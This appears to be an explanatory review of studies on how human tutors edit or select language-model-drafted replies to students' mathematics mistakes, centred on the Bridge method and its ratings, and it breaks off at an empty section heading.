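# Human oversight of language-model tutoring: editing or selecting model-drafted replies to student errors

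## Three ways to divide a reply between tutor and model

In online tutoring, a student and a human tutor work through problems by chat. When the student makes a mistake, the tutor tries to repair the misunderstanding behind it, which education researchers call remediation. Since 2023, several research groups have studied whether a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to prompts, can do part of this work. The human tutor stays in the conversation, but the arrangements differ in how much the tutor contributes to the reply and when. Most of the evidence comes from school mathematics.

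One exchange from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the differences. It comes from the records of a company that tutors American schoolchildren in first to fifth grade, in a lesson on addition and subtraction within 100. The tutor explained that they needed to subtract 6 from 15 and asked for the answer. The student replied, "it is 11?"

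The tutor in the session replied, "That was a good effort." An experienced teacher, working later from the transcript, opened with "Ah, almost!" and then counted down six numbers from 15 to reach 9. Given the same transcript, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrongly confirmed the student's answer, writing, "That's correct! Great job, 15 - 6 equals 11."

### How a model could get 15 − 6 wrong

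Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models can state false things fluently because they learn from their training text what plausible language looks like, and the usual ways of training and grading them then reward a confident guess over admitting they don't know. The researchers' prompt may have made this worse by limiting GPT-4 to one sentence, which left it little room to work out the subtraction before judging the answer.

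That reply is dated, and it was probably unusual even for GPT-4. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024), human annotators rated replies to 192 tutoring dialogues that ended in a student's mistake or confusion, and judged that GPT-4 recognised the mistake in 94% of them. Today's models make far fewer arithmetic slips than the models of 2023. Supervising tutors in a 2025 classroom trial found five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by a Google model. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) reports that 96.2% of GPT-5's replies were factually correct, though GPT-5 was also the judge.

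Models released after GPT-4 were still weak at bare arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most of the models had a noticeable error rate by twenty digits. A lesson on subtraction within 100 uses much shorter numbers.

Language models now have more trouble with teaching than with arithmetic. A 2026 model is very unlikely to praise a wrong answer, but it may well leave the student unsure what to do next. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), an automated judge scored replies from four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. The models identified the student's mistake in 91.5% to 100% of replies but made the next step clear in only 46.5% to 63.5%.

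### What a wrong answer is good for

A student could get 11 for 15 − 6 in several ways. A student who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will do 6 − 5 in the ones column, get 1, leave the ten alone and write 11. A student who loses count while counting down from 15 could also get 11, as could one who is guessing. Wang and colleagues use this exchange in their appendix as an example of a guess, because of the question mark.

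This is why teachers treat a mistake as an opportunity. A wrong answer gives the tutor more evidence of the student's thinking than a right one does, while there is still time to act on it. Different causes also call for different replies. Counting down would help the child who lost count. The child with the digit rule needs to see why 5 − 6 can't become 6 − 5, and will probably make the same error on 23 − 7 if nobody brings it up.

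There is fair agreement on what a good reply contains. Maurya and colleagues look for a reply that recognises and locates the mistake, offers correct guidance and makes the next step clear, in an encouraging tone and without revealing the final answer. The tutor-training lesson in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Tutors' Performance in Reacting to Students Making Math Errors* (2024) is stricter. It teaches tutors to praise the student's effort, draw attention to the error indirectly and guide the student toward correcting it. It treats telling the student exactly what to do, or simply supplying the answer, as undesirable. It is designed for work with students who have a history of struggling in mathematics and may take a blunt correction badly.

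Even the experienced teacher's reply falls short of that stricter standard, since the teacher does all the counting and stops on 9. It is still much better than the other two. A student who reads it learns that 11 is wrong and sees a working method to try on the next problem.

### Why novice tutors send stock phrases

"That was a good effort" does almost none of this. The student may not even realise that 11 is wrong. However, tutors on this platform routinely used such phrases to signal a mistake, so a regular user might have learned what they meant.

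Novice tutors, who have little training as teachers, often write this way. When Maurya and colleagues rated 60 novice replies from the same collection, 43% clearly recognised the mistake, 12% gave useful guidance and fewer than 2% made the next step clear. But 90% were rated encouraging in tone, and 80% did not reveal the answer, which is easy when a message contains no mathematics.

But those percentages come from a skewed sample. Wang and colleagues found mistakes by searching the transcripts for stock phrases such as "good try", "not quite" and "effort". If a tutor had responded to the 11 with a good question and none of those phrases, the reply would have been left out. The percentages therefore can't show how common stock replies are, only what they are like.

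*Tutor CoPilot*, a later study by Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), used automatic classifiers to sort about 241,000 tutor messages of every kind, not only replies to mistakes. Generic encouragement appeared in 12% of them, and 6% gave away the answer or an explanation leading to it. Only 3% asked the student to explain their reasoning. The classifiers make errors, and nearly half of the messages came from tutors who had a tool designed to improve these habits, so the percentages don't describe only unaided tutors.

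Wang and colleagues attributed the habit to a lack of experience in responding well in the moment. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because the tutors in that study were paid, full-time staff who had been at the company for about two years on average. They had been trained in how to respond to mistakes and told not to give answers away too soon. But a tutor has to work out from a few words what a child was thinking, choose a way to teach it and phrase that for a seven-year-old, all while the child waits. A stock phrase takes a second to send and can't contain a mathematical error, and giving the answer at least moves the lesson along.

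Better training would help, but it is expensive. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a coaching programme costs $4,800 or more per teacher per year. Workshops also take place outside the live sessions in which the difficulty arises.

### Who does what

Answering the 11 involves four jobs: diagnosing the error, choosing a strategy (a teaching move such as asking a question, giving a hint or simplifying the problem), writing the message, and checking it before the student sees it.

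| Arrangement | Diagnoses the error | Chooses the strategy | Writes the reply | Checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor alone | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor | Nobody else |
| Edit scheme | Model, implicitly, in its draft | Model | Model, with the tutor's revisions | Tutor |
| Select scheme | Tutor | Tutor | Model | Nobody, unless the tutor reads it before it goes out |
| Combined scheme | Tutor or model, depending on the tool | Tutor, from a list or from several suggestions | Model, with the tutor's revisions | Tutor |

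**Tutor alone.** In this comparison case, one person does all four jobs, and the first two are the easiest to skip under time pressure. The tutor who wrote "good effort" may have had a sound idea of why the student said 11, but did not share it with the student.

In the **edit scheme**, the model drafts a complete reply, and the tutor approves, revises or replaces it before it goes out. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a 2025 classroom trial that used this scheme, in which expert tutors reviewed every message the model drafted before the platform sent it.

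If a tutor had been given GPT-4's 2023 reply as a draft, they would have had to notice that 15 − 6 isn't 11 and discard the whole message, because nothing in it is worth revising. Most tutors who read the draft would surely catch that error.

A draft that is accurate but unhelpful is harder to deal with. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 pick its own error category and strategy before answering the same student, it wrote, "Are you sure about that? Let's try subtracting 6 from 15 again." Nothing in this is false, and a busy tutor could approve it in good conscience. But it is only a friendlier "please try again" and gives the student nothing new to work with. A tutor in the edit scheme has to judge both whether a draft is true and whether it is the right thing to teach. The second judgment depends on diagnosing the student's error, which the scheme doesn't require the tutor to do.

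The model can also be given a diagnosis of the student's error. In the 2025 trial, the platform supplied it with the question, the student's wrong answer and a written explanation of the misconception behind that answer. A chat transcript that ends in "it is 11?" doesn't include such an explanation.

In the **select scheme**, the tutor makes choices before the model writes. The tutor first picks an error category, which labels why the student went wrong, and then a strategy. Wang and colleagues drew up the lists with experienced mathematics teachers. Their error categories include a guess, a misreading of the question and a careless slip. They also ask the tutor for an intention, which is the purpose of the strategy, such as motivating the student or diagnosing the mistake. The program adds the tutor's choices to the prompt, along with the lesson topic and the recent conversation, and the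 model writes the reply.

With an expert's choices in the prompt, GPT-4 no longer called 11 correct. It suggested splitting 15 into 10 and 5, taking 6 from the 10 to leave 4, and adding the 5 back to make 9. This method suits a child who is stuck on the ones column. With randomly drawn choices, it wrote, "Actually, the correct answer is 9." The quality of the reply therefore depends heavily on the tutor's choices, and a tutor who misjudges the student can expect a fluent message that follows the wrong plan.

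The categories are also coarse. They describe how well the student understands, whatever the topic, so that tutors who aren't subject specialists can use them. No label identifies a specific error such as subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. A tutor who had spotted that habit would have to choose something like "has the right idea, but is not quite there" and rely on the model to infer the rest from the conversation.

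Choosing a reply is also different from checking it. GPT-4's better reply ended by stating that 15 − 6 = 9. A tutor who wanted the student to take the last step would want to cut that sentence, but the select scheme in its pure form doesn't allow edits.

In the **combined scheme**, the tutor chooses a strategy, or one of several suggested replies, and can then edit the text. For the 15 − 6 student, the tutor might pick "simplify the question", get the reply that splits 15 into 10 and 5, and delete everything after "take 6 from 10" so that the child has something left to do.

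Tutor CoPilot, which Wang and colleagues put into live sessions in 2024, is of this kind. When the tutor presses a button, three suggested replies appear. The tutor can edit one, ask for a new version or open a list of seven more strategies. The tutor can control the strategy and the wording but doesn't have to name the error before seeing suggestions, so the tool requires less diagnosis than the select scheme does. The tutor can also skip the tool and send a quick message such as "That was a good effort".

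### The 2023 proposal

Wang and colleagues had suggested this division of labour in the closing discussion of their 2023 paper. The tutor would make the decisions, the model would draft a reply from them, and the tutor would then edit the draft. This combines both schemes, since the tutor selects before the model writes and edits afterwards.

They had some reason to think that either could improve on the tutor's own reply. In blind comparisons of paired replies, teachers tended to prefer GPT-4's reply to the original tutor's even when the model had no expert choices to work from, and the preference was stronger when it did.

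But the paper tested neither scheme with live tutors. The choices in the prompts came from the model or from experienced teachers who had time to study a transcript, not from novices in the middle of a session. Nobody edited a draft, and no student read the new replies. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that students and teachers may disagree about which responses are useful or caring. Trials with working tutors followed in 2024 for the combined scheme and in 2025 for the edit scheme.

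## Choosing an error category and strategy before the model writes

The select scheme comes from a method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues called ReMath in *Step-by-Step Remediation of Students' Mathematical Mistakes* (2023). Their 2024 revision of the paper, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap*, renamed the method Bridge. It splits a teacher's reply into decisions that teachers normally leave unstated, so that a tutor can make them and a model can use them to write the reply.

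### Three decisions behind a reply

Two mathematics teachers developed the method with the researchers over several months. The researchers first gave them about 20 chat excerpts at a time, each ending in a student's mistake, and asked them to rewrite the tutor's reply. They then met to discuss the rewrites. After four meetings, it was clear that the teachers often formed a hypothesis about what the student was thinking and had various ways of testing it or acting on it. The researchers sorted these into lists and revised them until both teachers found them natural to use. Two more teachers then checked the result. Three of the four teachers had taught for more than eight years, and the other for six.

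Bridge involves deciding why the student went wrong, what to do about it, and what purpose that serves. Wang and colleagues illustrate five error categories with exchanges from real sessions.

| Error category | What the tutor asked | Student's answer | Why the label fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | The value of 15 − 6 | "it is 11?" | The student sounds unsure |
| Misread question | How many times 1,000 goes into 7,000 | "it cant" | The student may have swapped the numbers |
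| Careless slip | The value of 20 × 6 | 110 | The operation is right and the answer is slightly off |
| Right idea, not quite there | How to find the area of a rectangle | "multiplying" | The student doesn't mention length or width |
| Imprecise answer, or a tutor who is too picky | What someone should measure | "the dimensional area" | The tutor wanted "area" |

A tutor can also choose "not sure" or "none of the above".

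These examples show what the teachers did with nine of the strategies.

| Strategy | What the student had said | Gist of the teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept | 3³ is 9 | 3³ means 3 × 3 × 3. What is that? |
| Ask a question | The coordinates of a point are 300 | A point has an x and a y. Which one is 300? |
| Give a hint | "yes", to confirm a multiplication answer | Remember to carry the tens |
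| Suggest a strategy | A litre has 20 millilitres | Look at the prefix: "milli" means thousand |
| Show a worked example | Option c, in a multiplication question | 3 × 5 is 3 groups of 5, or 15. What is 2 × 4? |
| Make a minor correction | A rectangle has an area of 50 | Not quite. What are its length and width? |
| Offer a similar problem | 5 × 2 is 5 | 5 × 1 is 5. What about 5 × 2? |
| Affirm the answer | Area is "spase in side sompthing" | Yes, well done |
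| Encourage the student | "millions", when the tutor invited questions | Ask away! |

The list ends with "simplify the question" and "other." The researchers' search for stock phrases also picked up answers that were fine, so in the last two rows the student hasn't really made a mistake.

There are ten intentions, plus "other". Four are to correct, hint at, explain, and diagnose the mistake. Three are to clear up a misunderstanding, teach the topic or a method, and support the student's own thinking. The last three are to get the student to say more, motivate them, and tell them whether they have solved the problem.

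Asking for an intention as well as a strategy is useful because the same strategy can serve different purposes. The teacher who asked which coordinate was 300 meant to correct a mistake. When a student called 39 a prime number, a teacher also asked a question, "Hmm, what makes you say prime?", to find out what the student was thinking.

### How the choices reach the model

Wang and colleagues write the expert's reply as

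$$c_r^* \sim p(c_r \mid c_h, e, z)$$

Here $c_h$ is the conversation history, which consists of the lesson topic and the last few messages, ending with the mistake. The error category is $e$, and $z$ is the strategy and intention together. Any reply that a tutor might send is $c_r$, and $p(c_r \mid c_h, e, z)$ is the probability of that reply given the conversation history, error category, strategy and intention. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", and the star marks an expert's reply. Many replies are possible after a given mistake, and the choice of category, strategy and intention makes some much more likely than others.

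A language model also writes by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so the same formula describes how it uses the choices in its prompt. GPT-4 needed no extra training for this because the choices went into the prompt as plain text. The researchers limited replies to one sentence because the models' replies could otherwise be five to ten times as long as the tutors'.

Removing $e$ and $z$ from the formula leaves $p(c_r \mid c_h)$, which models a reply based on the conversation alone. The researchers could compare replies generated with and without these choices to measure how much they help.

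### What the raters preferred

The conversations came from one-to-one sessions in a school district in the southern United States in 2021–22. Wang and colleagues picked 350 excerpts at random and assigned each excerpt to two of the four teachers. Each teacher made the three choices and then wrote a reply. The researchers used 420 of the resulting 700 annotated examples for training models, 70 for validation and 210 for testing.

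The researchers then recruited other teachers online to compare replies in pairs. Each pair contained the novice tutor's original reply and a new one from a model or one of the experienced teachers. For each condition, three teachers judged each of 40 pairs without knowing who had written the replies. They decided which reply was more useful, which was more caring, which sounded more human and which they would rather send. Scores range from −2, a strong preference for the original, to 2, a strong preference for the new reply, with 0 meaning no preference. The overall score averages the four questions.

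| Source of the reply | Prefer | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, conversation only | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with random choices | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 with an expert's choices | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Experienced teacher | 1.26 | 1.02 |

The paper's headline gain of 76% comes from the "prefer" column:

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.54}{0.54} \approx 0.76$$

The same calculation on the overall scores gives 63%.

The 76% is the increase in GPT-4's lead over the novice's own reply, which is the zero point of the scale and was often a stock phrase. The same improvement would have produced a different percentage if the tutor had been stronger. The expert's choices raised GPT-4's score by 0.41 points, on a scale where one point separates "no preference" from "prefer". That closed 57% of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the experienced teachers.

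In their 2024 abstract, Wang and colleagues report that random choices score 97% lower than expert choices. The correct figure is almost certainly 67%, which they give in their introduction and which matches the fall from 0.95 to 0.32 in their table. A 97% loss would have left a score of about 0.03, level with the novice's reply.

Even so, 0.32 is lower than GPT-4's score of 0.54 with no choices. GPT-4 apparently followed its instructions even when they didn't suit the student, so a bad choice could make the reply worse than no choice. The raters still liked these replies slightly better than the novices' originals.

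These scores are not very precise. Each is based on 120 ratings, and the gap between random choices and no choices would disappear if about 26 of those ratings changed by one step. Only 10 of the 40 pairs were the same in every condition, so some conditions may also have had easier conversations. The gap between expert and random choices is almost three times as large and much harder to attribute to chance.

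### What each choice adds

In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the expert's error category without the strategy, and the strategy and intention without the error category.

| Expert choices in GPT-4's prompt | Useful | Caring | Human-sounding | Prefer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Error category | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
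| Strategy and intention | 1.08 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Giving GPT-4 the error category made its replies more caring but only slightly more useful. Giving it a strategy doubled their usefulness score but did not make them more caring. This makes some sense, since a category such as "the student is guessing" is a reason to be gentle but doesn't specify what to teach.

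Responses generated from the error category, strategy and intention together scored no better than those generated from the strategy and intention alone. This suggests that the model can do without the error category. But the teachers in this experiment had named the error before they chose a strategy, so their strategies already reflected a diagnosis. The result doesn't show whether a novice who skips that step would still choose a good strategy. Tutor CoPilot, which builds on Bridge, lets tutors choose a strategy without naming the error.

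Weaker models benefited less from the teacher's choices. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had an overall score of 0.27 with no choices, 0.13 with a strategy and intention, and 0.45 when the error category was added. It tended to respond to a strategy by correcting the student. When the teacher chose "provide a worked example" for 15 − 6, GPT-3.5 gave the answer, 9. Once the prompt also included the error category, it told the student to draw a number line, start at 15 and count back 6 spaces. This reply is arguably better than GPT-4's, because the student has to find the answer.

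The researchers also trained two much smaller models on the experienced teachers' replies. Raters often complained that these models got the facts wrong. One of them, given a strategy, wrote that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, "so he has 4 - 3 = 2 cookies left". Two tables of ratings in the paper are inconsistent for these small models, though not for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the small models' scores are weak evidence.

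### Would a working tutor get the same benefit?

The experienced teachers took between two and ten minutes over each example, whereas a novice in a live session has seconds.

By a rough calculation, a novice tutor would need to choose as well as an expert about 35% of the time to beat GPT-4's unaided "prefer" score of 0.54. This assumes that the novice's other choices are no better than random, which gives an average score of $0.32 + 0.63q$, where $q$ is the share of choices that are as good as an expert's. A novice who chose well half the time would score slightly higher than unaided GPT-4. However, people's bad choices aren't random. A tutor who is used to sending "good effort" might keep picking "encourage the student", and the model would then write a nicer message that is just as empty.

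Good choices don't guarantee a good reply either. GPT-4 gave away the answer to 15 − 6 even with an expert's choices. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original study's definition of usefulness did not explicitly penalise replies that give away the answer, so the raters had no particular reason to mark this down. The 0.95 may therefore partly reflect high ratings for replies that many teachers would want to edit.

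The one-sentence limit may have made this worse. The experienced teachers found a single message too short for many of their strategies, so the researchers let them imagine the student's next answer and continue the conversation. The teacher who asked for the length and width of the rectangle then had the imagined student supply them, recall how to find an area and multiply. GPT-4 had to fit its plan into one sentence, and a model that can't wait for the student's answer will often do the student's next step itself.

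However, the experiment may understate what a tutor could contribute, because many of the maths problems were on a shared whiteboard and never appeared in the chat. In one excerpt on rounding, the tutor offers a hint and the student replies "142", but the chat doesn't show the question. GPT-4 treated the task as rounding 142 to the nearest ten. Cho and colleagues found that only 122 of the 280 conversations in the validation and test sets clearly stated the problem.

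The experienced teachers also had only the transcript. A tutor in the session can see the whiteboard and would choose an error category knowing what the student was trying to do. That choice would give the model information it has no other way to get. A platform could also include the problem, its solution and whether the student's work is right in the prompt, as Petukhova and colleagues did for some of their models. This would help the model with the facts but would not show it how to teach the student.

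### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a newer model to repeat the original comparison, in which experienced teachers choose the error category and strategy for each student. But later work suggests that a tutor's choices now improve replies less, because models write better replies without them.

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, compared how expert tutors, novices and seven models replied to the same student mistakes. Some of the conversations came from Bridge's data. Nobody chose a strategy for the models. On average, the larger models came close to the experts in ratings of how well a reply identified and located the mistake, gave guidance and made the next step clear.

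However, the models were less likely than the experts to press students to check an answer or explain their reasoning, and replies that did so tended to get higher ratings. The models' replies were also longer and harder to read. A tutor could still make a difference by choosing "ask a question" with the intention of getting the student to say more, because these models did too little of this.

Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the 122 conversations in Bridge's data that stated the problem. Their prompt gave Bridge's three lists as a general procedure and left the model to apply it to each student. They compared this prompt with two other kinds of guidance, both written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness, care and sounding human.

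| Guidance in the prompt | Gain over no guidance |
|---|---|
| Bridge's three lists | 0.470 |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote from general knowledge | 0.432 |
| Steps that GPT-4o drew from 320 conversations with expert replies | 0.716 |

Instructions about how to respond to a mistake therefore still helped, but the teachers' lists were no better than instructions the model made up. What the teachers did in 320 conversations was a better guide than the lists they wrote.

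Much of the benefit may also come from tone. Replies based on a college's tutor-training tips, which had nothing to do with mathematics, scored about the same overall as replies based on the steps from the 320 conversations. They were more caring but less useful.

GPT-4o's score without guidance is perhaps more striking than the gains from guidance. The reported differences imply that it was within 0.05 points of the experienced teachers' score. In 2023, GPT-4 without a chosen error category or strategy outscored the novices by less than half as much as the teachers did.

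GPT-4o was rating its own work, which is a reason for caution. A second model, from xAI, gave similar results. Eight human tutors then rated 40 of the replies. Their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Because usefulness matters most for learning, the near-tie with experienced teachers is weaker evidence than it looks.

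Cho and colleagues found that, at least by their own scoring, this kind of guidance still improved the replies of two stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both date from autumn 2025 and are no longer at the frontier. The much weaker Claude 3 Haiku did not improve. GPT-3.5's trouble with strategies in 2023 fits the same pattern, because a model has to be capable enough to turn an instruction about teaching into a good sentence.

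The lists may also help tutors who write their own replies. In a second experiment, people with no experience of tutoring mathematics trailed the experienced teachers by 0.84 points without guidance and by 0.43 after studying Bridge's lists. With around 90 people in each group, the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance. Novices who studied the steps from the 320 conversations no longer trailed the teachers measurably, mostly because they wrote more caring replies.

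### Getting the model to follow the choice

A tutor's choice only matters if the model acts on it. According to *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring* (2024), most models often reveal the solution even when the prompt forbids it. It seems a model can also produce the right label without teaching well. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025), GPT-4o followed an instruction to label each recommendation with its intention, such as "encourage", about 98% of the time, but only about 55% of its responses to student errors passed a check of teaching quality.

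More specific intent labels may improve the model's replies. In *Intent Matters*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2025) trained a small model to write a teacher's next message from a label for its intent. With four broad labels, "Are you sure you need to add here?" and "Why do you think you need to add these numbers?" both count as "probing". With eleven labels, the first is a prompt to self-correct and the second is a request for an explanation. The model trained on eleven labels wrote better replies. But the labels came from the replies teachers actually wrote, so the model was always given the type of move a teacher had chosen. In a live session, a tutor or another model would have to choose that move first.

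Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, use activation steering rather than relying on the prompt. This technique adds a learned set of numbers to the model's internal calculations as it writes, to push it toward a particular teaching move. Thirty teachers steered a tutoring conversation with a simulated student by setting sliders for six moves, and 22 of them preferred the steered conversation to one from the same prompt with the sliders off.

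This is the closest recent test of the select scheme, because a person chose the strategy for a particular conversation. The test favored the scheme, though, because teachers could adjust the sliders and regenerate the conversation until they were happy with it, while nobody tuned the comparison conversation this way. The "student" was also another model.

The list of moves in PIVOT may be as useful as the steering, because several of the moves differ in how much of the answer they reveal. A "hint" narrows the problem, a "prompt" leaves the student only a word or a number to fill in, and an "assertion" states the answer. Bridge's "simplify the question" doesn't specify how much to reveal, so GPT-4 could follow it and still write out 15 − 6 = 9. A tutor who could choose "hint" could ask the model to reveal less.

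## Who should identify the error

In the select scheme, the tutor names the error, which makes sense only if the tutor is better than the model at identifying why a student went wrong. A platform could also leave the diagnosis to the model, or use questions whose wrong answers already indicate a cause.

### Experienced teachers often disagree

Two experienced teachers labelled each mistake in Bridge's data, so Wang and colleagues could count how often they chose the same label. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

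$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two people agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two teachers each label the same 100 mistakes, calling 80 of them guesses and 20 careless slips. If they assigned those labels without reading the mistakes, they would still agree on about 68, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If they actually agree on 84, which is halfway between 68 and 100, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

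| Decision | Same label | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error category | 48% | about 16% | 0.38 |
| Strategy | 26% | about 16% | 0.12 |
| Intention | 13% | about 11% | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement about errors to context missing from the chat. The labels fit this explanation. The teachers chose "not sure" 18% of the time and "none of the above" another 9%, so they named no cause in more than a quarter of cases.

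The disagreement about strategy is less worrying, because there are several good ways to teach the same thing. For 15 − 6, one teacher might count down from 15 and another might split 15 into 10 and 5. A child who doesn't follow one explanation may well follow the other. The intentions on the list also overlap. "Correct the student's mistake" and "clarify a student's misunderstanding" could describe the same message, which may partly explain the very low kappa.

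Disagreement about error categories is more worrying than disagreement about strategies, because two strategies can both be good, but a child who guessed 11 didn't also make a careless slip. If only one label can be right for each mistake, at most one teacher was right in the 52% of cases where they differed, so the teachers' average accuracy was at most 74%. Wang and colleagues didn't test novices on this task. A novice in a live session would have less time to decide but could ask the student a question first.

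### GPT-4's own choices

GPT-4 was worse than the teachers at identifying student errors. The error category it assigned matched a teacher's 37% of the time, with a kappa of 0.23. It attributed the error to a misread question in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the teachers, and used the category "has the right idea, but is not quite there" in 2% of cases, compared with 17% for the teachers.

GPT-4 chose the same strategy as a teacher 31% of the time, more often than the teachers matched each other. But its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.08. GPT-4 chose "ask a question" for 84% of mistakes, and this was also the teachers' most common choice, at 30%. Repeatedly choosing the most common strategy will often produce matches by chance. By entropy, a standard measure of variety, GPT-4's choices were about as varied as an even split between two strategies, while the teachers'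 were as varied as an even split among eight.

None of this seemed to hurt GPT-4's replies. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose an error category, then a strategy and intention, and write a reply based on those choices. These replies scored 0.84 overall, against 0.83 for replies based on an expert's choices. The two scores are effectively tied, since the gap would close if about five of the 480 answers behind a score moved by one step.

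An expert's choices raised GPT-4's overall score from 0.51 to 0.83, but GPT-4 got the same gain from its own choices. This weakens the case for having a person select, because much of the benefit may come from choosing a plan before writing. The plan still has to suit the student, since random choices lowered the score to 0.26. To improve the replies, a tutor using the select scheme therefore has to choose a better plan than the model does, and on these ratings even experienced teachers only matched it.

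However, each rater compared single replies, so they couldn't see that GPT-4 would ask a question after almost every mistake, which a student would notice within one session. ChatGPT's typical phrases also differed: they came from asking students to explain how they got their answer when it worked from an expert's choices, but were phrases like "correct answer" and "small mistake" when it worked from its own. Asking for an explanation gets the student to reveal their thinking, which a tutor needs when they don't yet know the cause of an error.

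### Checking the student's work first

Later researchers had the model examine the student's work before writing a reply. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, collected 1,002 worked solutions to word problems, some right and some wrong, and had teachers mark the first wrong step. Where two teachers marked the same solution, their kappa was 0.75, twice as high as for Bridge's error categories. The teachers had the correct solution and every step of the student's working, and they only had to say where it went wrong, which is much easier than saying why a child typed "it is 11?"

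Even detecting wrong solutions was difficult for models in 2024. The researchers used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model catches more wrong solutions and falls when it raises more false alarms.

| Model | Spotting a wrong solution | Same, given the correct solution | Finding the first wrong step | Same, given the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
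| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

When given the correct solution, both models became good at detecting that there was an error, but they were still quite poor at locating it.

Daheim and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 different kinds of diagnosis and had four teachers judge its replies in 40 conversations.

| Basis for the reply | Addresses the root cause | Factually correct | Gives a usable next step without the full answer |
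|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 30.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| With an error category like Bridge's | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| With a written description of the error | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |
| Human teacher's reply | 35.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% |

The description of the error roughly doubled the share of replies that addressed the cause, while the category didn't increase it. The teachers' judgments agreed only weakly, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the gap between a description and a category is large. A category such as "careless mistake" doesn't specify the mistake. The categories may also have been wrong, since a model seems to have chosen them, and GPT-3.5 had barely beaten chance at choosing categories in Wang and colleagues' test.

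This suggests changing the select scheme so that the tutor types a description of the error, such as "takes the smaller digit from the larger", instead of picking from a list. Typing would take a few seconds longer but give the model much more detail. A model wrote the descriptions in this experiment, so it remains unclear whether tutors would write equally useful ones.

When Llama 3's description was right, 82% of the replies addressed the root cause, compared with 42% when it was wrong. Part of that gap is probably due to problem length, because the model's descriptions were less often right for longer problems, which are also harder to reply to well.

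### What a model needs to be told

Petukhova and colleagues tested which facts most help a model reply to students. They trained small models under four conditions that varied whether the model received the correct solution and whether it was told if the student's work was right. GPT-5 then judged whether the replies were factually correct. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, after a first stage of training on example replies.

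| Information given to the model | Factually correct when the student was wrong | Factually correct when the student was right |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| Plus whether the student was right | 35.9% | 73.7% |
| Plus the correct solution | 26.5% | 71.0% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 78.1% |

Giving the model a simple "right" or "wrong" helped more than giving it a full solution. A model that has the solution still has to compare it with the student's work, and a model this small often miscopied a number while doing so.

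The pattern changed after a second stage of training, on pairs of better and worse replies. When students were wrong, the model now did about as well from the conversation alone (42.2%) as with both extra facts (42.6%). When students were right, the extra facts still raised its score from 54.1% to 76.2%, so at that stage they mainly stopped the model from finding fault with correct work. Training on more examples with altered numbers later brought the best version to 57.0% when students were wrong and 82.2% when they were right.

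GPT-5 scored above 95% in both situations, so a large model needs much less help with the facts. But it was better at identifying a mistake than at locating it. GPT-5 judged that 94% of its factually correct replies identified the student's mistake and 81% located it. A small model trained to evaluate tutors put these figures at 85% and 66%.

Ten people, mostly students and academics in language technology, also compared some of the replies. They preferred the best version of the small model to GPT-5 in about 54% of 35 comparisons, usually because GPT-5 had given away the answer. That is close to even, but it shows that more accurate replies don't always teach better.

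Petukhova and colleagues suggest building tutoring systems from separate parts for solving the problem, checking the student's work and writing the reply. They warn that a mistake in the solution would carry through to the check and the reply. This is a smaller worry in 2026 than in 2024, because current models rarely get school mathematics wrong.

### Finding the misconception

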